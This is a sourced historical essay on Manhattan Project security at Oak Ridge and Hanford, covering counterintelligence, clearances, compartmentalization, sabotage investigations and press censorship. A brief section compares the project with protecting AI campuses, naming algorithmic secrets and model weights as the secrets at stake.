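# Manhattan Project security and what it implies for protecting AI campuses

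## What the Manhattan Project had to protect and how its security was organised

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States Army took it over from civilian scientists in 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District (the District) to run it. The District's first offices were in Manhattan, and its headquarters moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 1943. Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who rose to major general, directed the project from September 1942 until 1946. At the peak, nearly 130,000 people worked on it. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, for production plants, new towns in three states and research at universities.

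An atomic bomb needs material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. Uranium with a high share of its rare light form, uranium-235, would serve, and so would plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. Making these two metals took more than 80 per cent of the project's money. At the Clinton Engineer Works in Oak Ridge, workers enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, with giant magnets at the Y-12 plant and by forcing uranium gas through fine barriers at the K-25 plant. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company Du Pont built and ran the first industrial-scale reactors, then called piles, to make plutonium. The third main site was the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where a staff under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs. They tested one in the desert on 16 July 1945. In August American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and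 a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

The District chose its three main sites partly for their isolation and ringed them with barbed wire and guarded checkpoints, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Much of the underlying research took place elsewhere, above all at the Radiation Laboratory of the University of California in Berkeley and the Metallurgical Laboratory of the University of Chicago, where isolation was not possible. The District also signed thousands of contracts with outside firms.

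### Secrets and adversaries

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a National Counterintelligence Center chapter that draws on Vincent Jones's official Army history, lists three reasons for the project's secrecy. Project leaders wanted to keep the Axis powers from learning that the Allies had any interest in atomic weapons. They feared that Germany in particular, if it found out, would speed up its own bomb programme and send spies and saboteurs. Most important militarily, they wanted the first bomb to come as a surprise.

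The most basic secret was that the project existed. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, who headed the wartime Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters to carry nothing about atomic energy, atom smashing or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief, Major General George Strong, had at first resisted the idea because they thought it might do more harm than good. Any editor could guess from such a list that uranium mattered to the war. District staff also read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

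The budget could also reveal the project. At first its funds came from general Army engineering money, and Congress did not know what it was paying for. That stopped working when project leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. With President Roosevelt's agreement, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June. Nearly all other members of Congress learned nothing about the project that year.

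Besides its existence, the project had to conceal its purpose, the methods used in its plants, the design of the bomb and the date when it would be ready. A June 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos gives an idea of what Groves guarded most closely. He, Oppenheimer and the Chicago director, Arthur Compton, named the people at each laboratory who could exchange information with the other. They barred some subjects altogether, including production reactors, military weapons and the timetable. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or one designated group leader visited Chicago. District security officers did not expect total secrecy in so large a project, so they aimed only to keep useful knowledge of the scientific ideas, industrial techniques and military objectives from getting out.

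Germany was the first adversary. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. In early 1943, according to Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), people believed America was in a desperate race with Germany. District officers expected spies and saboteurs from both Germany and Japan, but found no proof of Axis espionage during the war. In early 1944 the Military Policy Committee, the small body that supervised Groves, reported only "suspicious indications".

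The Soviet Union was an ally and, unlike the Axis powers, had a large staff legally in the United States, made up of diplomats, consuls, and officials who handled American lend-lease aid. Soviet officers recruited through the American Communist Party and its sympathisers, arguing that Washington was delaying victory by withholding information. By February 1943 FBI and Army agents knew that information about the Berkeley work was reaching the Soviets. From then on the District had evidence of Soviet espionage but none of the German espionage it feared. It learned of the spies at Los Alamos only after the war.

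### How the security organisation grew

Some of the project's security rules were in place before the Army took part. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States tried and failed to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. After war began in Europe, more scientists came to agree, and in April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council got most of them to hold back sensitive papers. In June the uranium work came under the National Defense Research Committee, a government body. Its regulations required compartmentalization (giving people only the information they needed for their own jobs), classification of sensitive material, and a clearance for every employee (official permission to handle secrets after a background check). The Army later built on these rules.

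Practice lagged behind. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, a transcript from January 1965, Groves recalled "great carelessness" when he took over. He said it was so bad that James Conant, one of the project's civilian leaders, borrowed an officer from Army intelligence. The officer went to Berkeley under some sort of cover and learned a great deal because the scientists talked freely in front of him. Groves may have exaggerated, since he was describing problems he had inherited, but he added that Conant and Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, had asked him to tighten security.

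The borrowed officer was John Lansdale, a trial lawyer from Cleveland, who stayed with the project. Colonel James Marshall, the first head of the District, had formed a Protective Security Section soon after his appointment in June 1942 to deal with personnel, plants and documents. For counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, Marshall turned to the War Department's intelligence staff, G-2. Its chief, Strong, gave the job to Lansdale.

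Lansdale set up his own reporting channel inside the Army. He visited each of the service commands, the regional commands that ran Army affairs at home, and asked each to pick one officer who would report directly to him, bypassing that officer's own intelligence chief and commanding general. His group worked from the Pentagon under a cover name, the Investigation Review Branch. It formally belonged to G-2, but in practice Groves directed it. An agreement between the Army, the Navy and the FBI limited the Army's responsibility to its own employees, civilians under military control and much of the munitions industry, so a Soviet agent who worked for none of these was chiefly the FBI's responsibility.

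By early 1943 the project had outgrown the arrangement. In February Strong moved two captains, Horace Calvert and Robert McLeod, to District headquarters, where they set up an Intelligence Section under Calvert. In July Calvert also took over the Protective Security Section, so that one office dealt with guards, documents and spies. The office moved to Oak Ridge with the rest of headquarters in August.

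The War Department then nearly dismantled this system by deciding that G-2 would give up its domestic counterintelligence work from 1 January 1944, to save money and free staff for service overseas. The regional commands would run investigations and keep the files on individuals. Groves thought this would be ruinous. He said in the Nuclear Museum interview that if a man under watch in New York moved to Baltimore, the Baltimore office would know nothing about him. He also repeated a rumour that Eleanor Roosevelt had caused the change to protect people with Communist records. He based this only on the word of people he trusted, and the National Counterintelligence Center cites just the savings and the need for staff overseas.

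Lansdale asked for an exemption and failed to get one, so Groves took the group out of G-2 altogether. By his own account he had his pick of G-2's people and chose close to 200. The officers were mostly young lawyers, and the enlisted agents had been detectives, police sergeants and insurance adjusters who already knew how to investigate. They became the District's own Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC) Detachment. According to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016), the Army organised it on 18 December 1943 with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents, and over the next year it grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents.

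Accounts differ on who was in charge of security. Tagg, an Army historian, describes Lansdale as chief of intelligence and security for the entire project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves brought Lansdale to Washington as his special assistant and left the District's security to Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons at Oak Ridge. Groves's recollection fits both accounts. Lansdale was formally a staff officer who should have worked through Parsons, but "he was the boss", and he caused friction with Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Marshall's successor, by giving direct orders to men under Nichols's command.

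In February 1944 Parsons's office became a full division and moved into the district engineer's office. He ran eleven branch offices, spread from New York to Pasadena. Branch officers usually worked beside the local area engineer, serving as security officer for that engineer and intelligence officer for Parsons. They took orders from the District but could communicate directly with the intelligence director of the Army's regional command. Their written reports went to a single evaluation branch at Oak Ridge, which gave the District the central files that Groves had feared losing.

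Besides looking for spies, Parsons's people investigated every fire, accident and breakdown that had no obvious normal cause, because a saboteur who stopped one process could delay all the others. CIC agents served as drivers and bodyguards to Oppenheimer, Compton, Ernest Lawrence of the Radiation Laboratory and the physicist Enrico Fermi. From 1943 Groves placed other agents undercover in the project's offices, laboratories and plants.

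Late in 1944 Groves commissioned a secret account of all this work, the Manhattan District History, now public with some passages blacked out on the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* website. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes its totals of more than 1,000 "general subversive investigations", more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one case agents traced a series of sermons by Southern clergymen on the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

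The National Counterintelligence Center writes that investigators found about one hundred instances of espionage, but the District History counts about one hundred cases in which they only suspected it. Neither count measures how much information leaked. The District History expresses the mistaken belief that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reproduces that passage from a page the government released late.

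### Clearance, and Groves's priority

Tagg credits Lansdale's organisation with 400,000 background investigations, roughly three for every job at the project's peak. Turnover and rejected applicants would explain the surplus. The CIC Detachment never had many more than 300 people, so most of those checks must have been brief, even with help from civilians the District hired and records from other agencies.

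Everyone first went through a routine check. Investigators followed it with a much more thorough one if the results pointed to a possible risk or included too little information to judge the person. The second check was typically for scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, above all from countries under Axis control. Permanent surveillance squads did this work, using telephoto cameras and concealed recorders when needed, and field officers could draw on information from the FBI and other agencies. At the Tennessee site, a board reviewed security cases.

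A person could still be cleared after a bad result in the background check. Trained people were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk in each case against what the person could contribute to the bomb. Groves later summarised his rule as "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." Every security decision, including clearances, came second to finishing the weapon.

Groves's most notable application of the rule concerned Oppenheimer, who had only an interim clearance when Groves made him head of Los Alamos in February 1943. Oppenheimer's wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists, and until the spring of 1942 he had given money to Spanish war relief through party channels. The National Counterintelligence Center says he was never a member himself. On 29 June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who ran counterintelligence for the Army on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer "may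 still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer or train a deputy who might replace him later. He preferred a third option, which was to bring Oppenheimer to Washington for a stern talk about the Espionage Act and give him two bodyguards, who would supposedly protect him from Axis agents but would also keep watch on him.

In July Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay", regardless of what was in the file, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later Groves told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Putting speed first meant in practice that the general responsible for delivering a bomb could overrule the officers responsible for protecting the project, as Groves did here.

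### Compartmentalization

Clearance determined who could handle secrets, and compartmentalization limited how much each cleared person could learn. Under District regulations, a person could have classified information only if he needed it to do his job, and only as much as was "necessary for him to execute his function". An engineer who needed the drawings of a pump could therefore see them and still have no right to know what the plant made. To enforce this, the regulations directed managers to divide employees into small teams, each on its own phase of the work, and not to let them inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. The policy applied regardless of rank, including to officers, officials of the executive branch and members of Congress.

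The civilian bodies that ran the uranium work before 1942 had applied compartmentalisation mainly to research. The Army extended it to almost everything. District staff split up the blueprints of the production plants so that each piece revealed as little as possible of the whole. They barred commercial firms from making and assembling a piece of equipment in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the materials were for. Major sites, materials and even well-known scientists received code names. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. Investigators checked contractors' recruitment programmes and stock registration filings for anything that might give the work away.

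Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He wrote that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...", and he thought this also made people work better by keeping them off other people's problems. Many of the scientists thought it slowed them down. It also made the security staff's job harder, because they could not tell most workers why the secrecy mattered and had to appeal to patriotism and to loyalty to the men at the front.

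Under compartmentalization, a disloyal employee can give away only what their job requires them to know. An insider is a person with authorised access who passes secrets out or helps someone else do so. Compartmentalization works well against insiders with narrow jobs but does very little against one whose job is to design the bomb.

### The comparison with AI campuses

People compare these wartime sites with AI campuses, which are sites of one or more very large data centres used to train and run AI models, because both bring together, in a few places too big to hide, enormous spending, scarce specialists and secrets that foreign intelligence services want. The two kinds of secret that matter most at an AI campus are algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models, and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A person can carry algorithmic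 secrets out in memory or notes, much as a physicist could describe the design of the bomb to a courier from memory. Model weights have no close wartime counterpart, because a thief who copies them has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. A spy who explained how the Y-12 plant worked had given Moscow a plan, and Soviet engineers still had to build and run their own plant to get uranium for a bomb.

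## Oak Ridge: guarding a city whose workers did not know the product

At Oak Ridge the District had to guard a whole city as well as its plants. The Manhattan District's official history gives the area of the Clinton Engineer Works as 93 square miles. Employment there peaked at 82,000 in May 1945, and the population reached about 75,000 that summer. Planners first designed the town for 13,000 people, then for 42,000 and later for 66,000. Most residents were civilians living inside a closed military area.

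Security influenced the choice of land. The planners wanted a government-owned site between the Allegheny and Rocky Mountains, with terrain that would make security easier. According to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*, the Tennessee site had fairly flat areas for large plants, with protective hills between them. Groves chose it in September 1942, and by mid-February 1943 the Army had removed most of the 1,000 families who lived there.

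The Clinch River enclosed the reservation on three sides, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. The Army fenced the exposed northern side, and armed guards patrolled it. State Highway 61 had run through the site, so the Army closed it and rerouted traffic to the north.

The state government learned little more than the displaced farmers did. Ray Smith, historian of the Y-12 plant, writes that Governor Prentice Cooper received no official notice until July 1943, eight months after construction started. Colonel Nichols sent a lieutenant to Nashville with a copy of the presidential proclamation that put the area outside state control. The lieutenant did not tell Cooper what the area was for.

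### Gates, badges and guards

The reservation had seven gates, and every resident over twelve had to wear a badge, according to Y-12's *A brief overview of some historical details of Oak Ridge, part 1*. An employee's badge showed the wearer's photograph, job and clearance level, as the Nuclear Museum describes, so a guard could check who a person was and roughly where they belonged. Military police staffed the checkpoints day and night. Many workers lived outside the fence, and 850 buses brought them in from surrounding cities, so traffic was heavy.

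Robert McLeod, by now a major and Parsons's deputy, oversaw security on the reservation. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, one branch under him ran the civilian guard force and the military police. It also coordinated separate security offices at K-25, Y-12 and X-10, where an experimental reactor had been making small amounts of plutonium since November 1943. Another branch monitored security inside the plants and the shipment of classified materials and equipment. Separate offices suited compartmentalization, since employees at Y-12 normally had no business at K-25.

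The town had no ordinary local government. A division of the District provided municipal services, directly or through contractors, and its chief was in effect the town manager. The federal government owned nearly everything, so the District controlled the houses, schools and shops as well as the gates. Security duties could overlap with ordinary town jobs. When Arthur Compton stayed at Oak Ridge, his bodyguard, a former Chicago policeman, served in the local police force.

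Elected officials could not get in easily either. Late in 1943 the War Department talked Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, out of a trip to the site. In February 1945 Engel told the Under Secretary of War that he had heard rumours of extravagance, and this time he insisted on an inspection before he would approve more money. Stimson and another committee member persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but had to promise him a visit to some of the installations. In May, after President Truman agreed, Groves and Nichols guided Engel and four colleagues around the Clinton works for two days. The five returned to Washington ready to support the budget.

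The gates stayed in place until 19 March 1949, when the public could enter the city for the first time. After that, guard stations on the roads to the three plants kept those areas closed. These barriers worked against outsiders but did little against a spy whom the District had hired, cleared and given a badge. To guard against such spies, the District relied on limiting what each employee could learn.

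### Running the machines without knowing the product

The Y-12 plant depended on 1,152 calutrons, machines in which a powerful magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter form, uranium-235, curves a little more sharply than the common uranium-238 and lands in a different collector. The women at the control cubicles adjusted knobs to keep the machines running, which they could do from training alone.

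Gladys Owens was one of these operators. Smith writes that when she returned to Oak Ridge in 2004, she told him she had never known what she was doing and asked him to show her. He began to explain that her knobs had changed the setting of a rheostat, a variable electrical resistor. She interrupted to say she still did not know, but she remembered that the magnets would pull the bobby pins out of her hair and stick them to the walls.

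The project used small teams, split up blueprints and divided orders for raw materials, so engineers, builders and suppliers, like the operators, saw only fragments of the work. Most employees knew only about the work at their own site, and most did not know exactly what their own building made.

At Y-12, project officials went further and gave employees a plausible but false account of both the process and the product. They presented it as confidential and warned employees that they were hearing it only to help them do their jobs. The warning probably made the story more convincing. A false explanation also had an advantage over silence, because people who think they have an answer are less likely to keep looking for one.

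Workers at K-25 heard only that they were part of a secret military effort to support the war. Supervisors told them not to discuss their tasks, or even the location of their jobs, with others on the site, according to the K-25 History Center's *Life in Happy Valley*. The District repeated the message in training films, inserts in pay packets, stickers on telephones and editorials in the project's newspapers. Security officers also classified the word "uranium", so even the people who handled the material could not use its name.

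*Y-12* puts the plant's wartime workforce at 22,482 and suggests that maybe 100 of them, less than half of one per cent, had a clue about what was being done. These were chemists and other scientists. The 100 is a historian's estimate, and some workers may have guessed more than they admitted. One hint for anyone who knew chemistry was that the numbers of the buildings that processed uranium began with 92, uranium's atomic number.

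An operator who did not know the product could still have described details such as the size of the magnets, the number of machines and how fast the plant was growing. She could not have explained what they meant, but a foreign intelligence service with physicists to consult might have worked that out. Compartmentalization on the shop floor therefore had to be combined with persuading workers not to talk and watching whether they did.

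### Informants: what the records show and what residents remembered

The best-known story about surveillance at Oak Ridge comes from the 43 Club, a social club that people who had been there in 1943 formed after the war. As Smith tells it, a man said at the end of the club's second meeting that he had been required to keep a stack of blank cards during the war. If he heard anyone talk about the project, he had to write down what was said, who said it and where, and mail the card to the "ACME Finance Company". If he heard nothing all week, he had to send a blank card. He asked whether anyone else had done the same, and about half the people in the room raised their hands.

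If the story is accurate, security officers had recruited many ordinary residents to report on their neighbours. The requirement to send a blank card would have been a sensible precaution, since a colleague who saw someone posting an envelope could not conclude that they had reported anybody. But Smith gives no date or attendance figure for the meeting and cites no wartime document. His account is second-hand and relies on what people recalled after the war. Half of an unknown attendance could be ten people or a hundred, so it can't be used to estimate the number of informants in the whole city.

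Official accounts support a narrower claim, that trained agents of the CIC Detachment worked in disguise. Tagg writes that Lansdale's agents went undercover to monitor local rumours about the project's installations. A passage of the Manhattan District History, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and another who rose from bell hop to bell captain within a few months. Others posed as electricians, painters, exterminators and gamblers. The passage covers the project as a whole and does not place the hotel in Oak Ridge.

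The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a detachment of a few hundred people had good reason to want informants in a city of 75,000. Records document the agents, but so far only recollections support the story of the neighbours with their cards. Researchers could begin testing that story with the surviving Y-12 files. The National Archives' *Atomic Energy Commission and the Secret City of Oak Ridge* (2012) lists among them security protocols and training material, background checks, letters rejecting applicants for clearance, and a report of visitors for 1943.

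### Failed magnets and nails in the cables

Groves ordered his staff to report any suspicion of sabotage to him at once. One such case arose at Y-12, where the first large magnets began to malfunction after running for only a short time. Their coils were made of silver because copper was scarce, and the Treasury had lent the plant 14,700 tons of it. Engineers took one magnet apart and found that rust and dirt in its oil cooling system had bridged the gaps between the coil's silver bands. They blamed the manufacturer for poor standards of cleanliness.

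Two former FBI agents also came to Y-12 to find out whether anyone had sabotaged the calutrons. They found no evidence of it, according to Smith, and stayed in the plant until the end of the war without anyone suspecting who they were. Although the failure was an accident, the National Counterintelligence Center treats it as important because it showed how vulnerable the plant was. If a little dirt in the oil could stop the magnets, an employee could have stopped them deliberately.

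During construction of the K-25 plant, which began in 1943, inspectors discovered that someone had deliberately driven nails through the rubber coverings of underground electric cables running from the powerhouse to the main building. Investigators never identified who had done it, but they concluded that the evidence strongly suggested disgruntled employees rather than enemy agents.

Investigators could not definitely trace any of the project's suspected sabotage to an enemy agent. That is a good result, but some of the damage may still have been deliberate. If the investigators were right about the nails, people the District had let through the gates attacked a vital power line, and the guards, badges and investigation did not reveal who they were. An agent with better tools and a clearer aim would have had the same access.

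### The uranium storage hazard

Compartmentalization also created a safety hazard. If enough uranium-235 lies close together, neutrons released by each splitting atom can split others in a chain reaction. In a storeroom, the radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the uranium would not explode like an atomic bomb. Enriched uranium in solution looks just like ordinary uranium in solution, and workers who did not know what enrichment was for had no reason to handle the two differently.

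*Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman's talk about his years as a junior physicist at the New Mexico laboratory, gives the fullest account of how this came to light. The Oak Ridge plant was then separating only minute amounts of uranium-235, and its staff were practising how to purify it. They also had to measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but they kept getting this wrong despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos.

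Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting Oak Ridge himself. The Army refused at first, citing its policy of keeping all the information from Los Alamos in one place. It relented when Segrè insisted that the measurements would otherwise never come right. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They said yes, and he asked whether it might explode.

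Army officers had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman gives as about 20 kilograms, and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at one time. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman says a chain reaction in water needs less than a tenth as much material, perhaps only a hundredth. The officers were more confident than they should have been because they had been given the figure for a bomb without the physics that limited where it applied.

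Oppenheimer then telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note every place where material would collect. At Los Alamos two groups calculated how much could safely accumulate. Robert Christie's group worked on solutions in water, and Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Christie was supposed to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the papers strapped to his back.

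Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack in the next room, against the other side of the same wall. Neutrons could pass through the wall, so the two stacks had to count as one. Feynman went through the whole plant and that night worked out simple remedies. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space the boxes apart according to fixed rules.

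Before Feynman could present this to the company's engineers, the lieutenant escorting him relayed a colonel's instruction to tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman objected that people could not reliably follow rules unless they understood the reasons for them. Oppenheimer had told him what to say if he met resistance, so he said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then let him go ahead.

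Once the engineers understood the principle, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. A few months later Feynman returned to check the drawings for a new building that would handle the separated material. The engineers had designed it so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. Feynman could not read the blueprints well, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if it got stuck, hoping to learn whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real fault. Feynman had found it by luck, but the engineers could recognise it only because they now knew what to look for.

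Feynman told these stories long after the war to amuse an audience. He does not date the visits, but the earliest must have taken place after Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and before Oak Ridge was producing enriched uranium in quantity. He was not present when Segrè toured the plant, so his account of the conversation there is second-hand. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. His claim that the plant would have blown up without the warning is harder to judge, although the physics behind the danger is sound.

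Other scientists made larger claims about the harm done by compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told a congressional committee after the war that it had hidden the possibility of making enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that otherwise "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Nobody can test that figure, because it depends on how quickly people would have put the facts together. James Franck, another physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict about secrecy, but spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. The storage hazard is a smaller matter but easier to assess, because the missing information was elementary at Los Alamos, one visitor could explain it in a meeting, and the lack of it had put lives at risk.

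### What most workers never learned, and who had to know more

Most Oak Ridge workers and residents did not learn what the city had been making until 6 August 1945, when newspapers reported that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had come from there. According to Y-12, many residents had never heard the word "uranium" before.

Some workers had to know more, because the plants depended on one another. K-25 began producing in stages from February 1945. Along with S-50, a smaller plant that separated uranium by heat, it supplied partly enriched uranium to Y-12. Y-12 enriched it further in two stages and sent the final product to Los Alamos. The staff who measured the material between steps had to know how enriched it was. After Feynman's visit, the engineers who designed storage rooms and pipework also had to know why the amount of material mattered.

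Emergencies brought in still more people with broad knowledge. A District report for August 1944, listed by the National Archives, mentions moving chemists to Y-12 to help with urgent problems. They came from the Chicago laboratory, the X-10 laboratories and Iowa State College, so they already knew about other parts of the project. Health and safety work also took people into many buildings, since a hazard in one room could depend on what was on the other side of the wall. A foreign intelligence service would have learned little from one of the thousands of machine operators at Oak Ridge and a great deal from someone in a job like these. Smith names George Koval, a drafted soldier, among the spies who worked there.

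## Hanford: a vast construction site that could not be hidden

In late 1942 Groves concluded that the Clinton Engineer Works in Tennessee was too small for both the uranium and plutonium plants, and he chose a second site on the Columbia River in eastern Washington State. According to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*, the new site covered 400,000 acres (about 625 square miles), nearly seven times the area of Clinton. About 1,500 people lived there, in the villages of White Bluffs, Hanford and Richland and on the surrounding farms. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the government told them in early 1943 that it had acquired their land under its war powers. Most had left by mid-July.

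Du Pont designed, built and ran the plants. It was very reluctant to take on such a speculative job, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the company and the government drew up in September 1943.

Du Pont and the Army spread the plants across the desert. Each of the three reactors had its own area, about a mile square, on a bend of the river and about six miles from the next. The plants that separated plutonium from the reactors' used uranium were about ten miles to the south, beyond Gable Mountain. Workshops for making uranium fuel, with a small test reactor, were even farther away. The planners chose these distances so that a disaster in one area would not stop work in another. The distances probably helped security too, since reactor workers had no reason to go near the separation plants.

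### The camp and the operators' town

Companies normally housed construction workers and plant operators beside the plant, but the radioactivity at Hanford made that unsafe. Scientists advised that operators should live at least ten miles from the reactors and separation plants. The Army and Du Pont therefore set up separate communities for builders and operators. They put the builders in a temporary camp at the old Hanford town site, about six miles from the nearest plant. This location let Du Pont start the most distant plants while builders still lived in the camp.

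The operators lived at Richland, about 25 miles from the main plants. *Hanford Engineer Works Village* (Arksey, 2009) explains that Richland was far enough from large towns to preserve secrecy, yet close enough for workers to commute by bus. It had been a farming village of 200 people, and its population reached 15,401 in the spring of 1945.

Richland looked much less guarded than the other project towns, and a casual visitor would have taken it for an ordinary wartime boomtown. The Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site* describes a fenced headquarters in the middle of town but no high fence around the town itself like the one at Los Alamos. Du Pont provided the police, fire service and rubbish collection.

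Security was tighter at the plants. A guard force, passes and badges kept unauthorised people out of certain working areas, according to the Manhattan District's history of the construction. Patrols used cars, aircraft and isolated stations, all linked by two-way radio. The Army housed the military police in a smaller camp near the fuel workshops once builders no longer needed it. Local union officials could not operate on the working site, although managers let national representatives in two or three times to settle disputes over which trade should do a job.

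There were also barriers inside the construction camp. A speaker in the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Construction Camp* recalled barbed wire around the women's barracks. Managers housed Black and white workers in separate barracks and trailer camps. The District's historians wrote that Black workers had asked for this and were not barred from other parts of the camp. However, the District ran the segregated camp, and its historians' account includes no testimony from the workers.

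### Recruiting for a secret

The size of the workforce made the site impossible to hide. Employment by all contractors peaked at 45,090 on 21 June 1944, according to the District's historians, and the camp's population reached 51,000, including families in trailers. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, about twice the peak workforce. The recruiters worked in 746 cities across 47 states, with advertising arranged through the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that allocated civilian labour.

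Anyone who followed the supply figures could also have seen that something very large was under way. Railways delivered 40,000 carloads of material during construction. Du Pont placed about 47,000 purchase orders, and the government another 7,200. Federal agencies increased the food rations for three surrounding counties in proportion to their growing population and allowed workers extra petrol because of the distances.

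Many recruits did not stay long. Temperatures ranged from 110 degrees Fahrenheit to 18 below zero, and the nearest cities were far away. So many people quit after dust storms that workers called the dust "termination powder". About half of those who left did so within four weeks. New arrivals often reached the railway station at Pasco in the middle of the night with nowhere to sleep, until managers set up a committee to meet the trains.

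To keep workers, managers began in November 1943 to refund the rail fare of anyone who worked satisfactorily for four months, and to pay the fare home after three more. They also added a theatre, dances, taverns and sports. Turnover fell substantially, according to the Department of Energy, but security officers still had to contend with the people who had left. They could all describe the camp and the enormous concrete buildings to friends at home, though few could have explained what the buildings were for.

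The labour shortage also made secrecy harder to maintain. In the autumn of 1943 the project manager and the senior Army engineer at Hanford visited regional manpower offices that were sending too few workers. To show how urgent the need was, they let the directors read secret letters from Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, and Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson. Officials also invited draft board members to inspect the site, because the Army could tell them little about the jobs of the men it wanted to keep. When manpower officials heard bad reports about living conditions, the District invited some of them to see the camp, although its staff recognised that this was irregular for security. In each case outsiders learned how important or how large the project was, but there is no sign that anyone told them what it made.

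Compartmentalization applied to the builders, as it did at Oak Ridge. Even key employees and supervisors could not have a complete picture of the plant, so Du Pont's most senior managers directed the work closely. According to the Washington Secretary of State's *Ended the War*, only a handful of workers understood their true mission, but it gives no figure. Du Pont's carpenters could pour a building's concrete without knowing about plutonium, though they could see that some walls were extraordinarily thick.

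### What the neighbours and the press could know

Local resentment became a security problem in the spring of 1943. The Army's seizure of land had already angered people nearby when Du Pont began looking for housing for thousands of workers. Rumours spread, newspapers criticised the project, and local officials made baseless claims, all of which drew attention to a place that the Army wanted people to ignore.

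Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, the engineer in charge of the site, and his staff responded by speaking at service clubs in the surrounding towns. They corrected false stories about Du Pont's role and tried to win goodwill, which the National Counterintelligence Center considers essential to the project's security. Residents with grievances had a reason to ask questions in public, and Matthias could resolve some grievances without revealing the plant's purpose.

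With the national press, the District relied on the voluntary code under which editors and broadcasters already avoided certain military subjects. Vannevar Bush proposed extending the code to atomic energy in February 1943. Groves and Strong objected at first but gave way, mainly because Nathaniel Howard, an assistant director of the Office of Censorship and a former Cleveland newspaper editor, insisted that nothing else would keep the project out of the papers.

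Byron Price's request of 28 June 1943 extended an existing ban on discussing secret weapons and experiments. The request covered the production or use of atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting and anything equivalent. It also covered military uses of radium or radioactive materials, heavy water, high-voltage discharge equipment and cyclotrons, which accelerate particles. Price asked the press not to mention plutonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, thorium, deuterium or any of their compounds.

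The list showed every editor the word "plutonium", which District staff replaced with a code name in their own papers. It omitted graphite, which formed the core of the Hanford reactors. Graphite was a common industrial material, so a ban might have been hard to apply and would have attracted attention.

Officials allowed local papers to print some news about Hanford. The Office of Censorship argued that complete silence about such a large site would attract more notice than a few carefully controlled stories. The land seizures, for example, had displaced many people and led to court cases, and readers in Washington and Oregon would have wondered why their newspapers did not mention them. Papers could therefore report such events as long as they did not reveal why the government wanted the land or connect Hanford with the project's other sites. Groves agreed, and the District sent representatives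 to ask local editors, publishers and radio operators to cooperate. It used the same approach around Oak Ridge.

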